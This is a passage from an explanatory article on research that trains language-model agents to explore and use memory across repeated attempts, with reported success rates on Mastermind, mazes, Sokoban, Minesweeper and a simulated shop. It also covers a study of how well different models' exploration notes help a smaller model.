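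Lin and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that the skill transfers, because they tested their model on games it had never practised. Besides the mazes, they used a version of Mastermind in which the player has three guesses per attempt to find a three-digit code. On the third attempt, the 8-billion-parameter model succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 27% for the original model and 21% for a model trained on the same training games with reward for single attempts. The 14-billion-parameter model trained across attempts matched GPT-5.2, a leading model from December 2025, on the average of the two games. Larger models gained most on the third attempt and little on the first, as expected if they used early attempts to gather information.

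Better use of memory probably explains most of the gain in Mastermind. The game has only 120 possible codes, and each guess typically rules out about four fifths of the remaining ones. Six different guesses over two attempts would normally identify the code, so a model that still fails on the third attempt has either repeated guesses or failed to combine the clues. In the mazes, the effect on exploration was as modest on the third attempt as on the second. After two failures, the model visited 1.5 new places, compared with 1.3 for the model trained on single attempts and 0.9 for the original.

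*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* tests how much access to memory contributes. The model trained on single attempts received the same records and written reflections as the model trained across attempts. The table shows success within three attempts.

| Training and memory | Sokoban | Minesweeper | Simulated shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempts, no memory | 44.1% | 55.1% | 75.2% |
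| Single attempts, records and reflections | 47.9% | 60.4% | 74.0% |
| Across attempts, records and reflections | 55.9% | 74.4% | 89.1% |
| Across attempts, reflections only | 56.4% | 80.5% | 92.8% |

Access to memory accounts for about a third of the difference in Sokoban, a quarter in Minesweeper and none in the shop. The rest comes from training, which could have improved either exploration or the use of memory. The training rewarded each reflection according to the next attempt's result, so the model learned to write useful notes as well as to act. In Sokoban, the whole board is visible and the instructions state the rules, so there is no hidden map to discover, and the model's gain must come mainly from learning from failed plans. Both kinds of training used the same number of attempts, but training across attempts took about twice as long because each attempt had to wait for the one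 before.

In May 2026, Ye and colleagues published tests that separated exploration from task performance more directly. They let various models explore without a task for up to 100 steps, then gave each model's notes to the same 4-billion-parameter model, which carried out the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 89.5% coverage, and its notes raised the smaller model's success rate by 8.6 percentage points. GPT-4.1 reached 49.3% coverage, and its notes raised the success rate by 2.0 points. The small open models reached at most 31%, and their notes slightly lowered the success rate.

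The same method shows that training for exploration can improve results by making exploration better. In a simulated household, an explorer trained partly for coverage discovered more than an explorer trained only on tasks. Its notes also helped the smaller model more, though some of that benefit may come from clearer notes rather than better exploration. With only ten steps to explore, both explorers' notes made the smaller model do worse than it did without notes.
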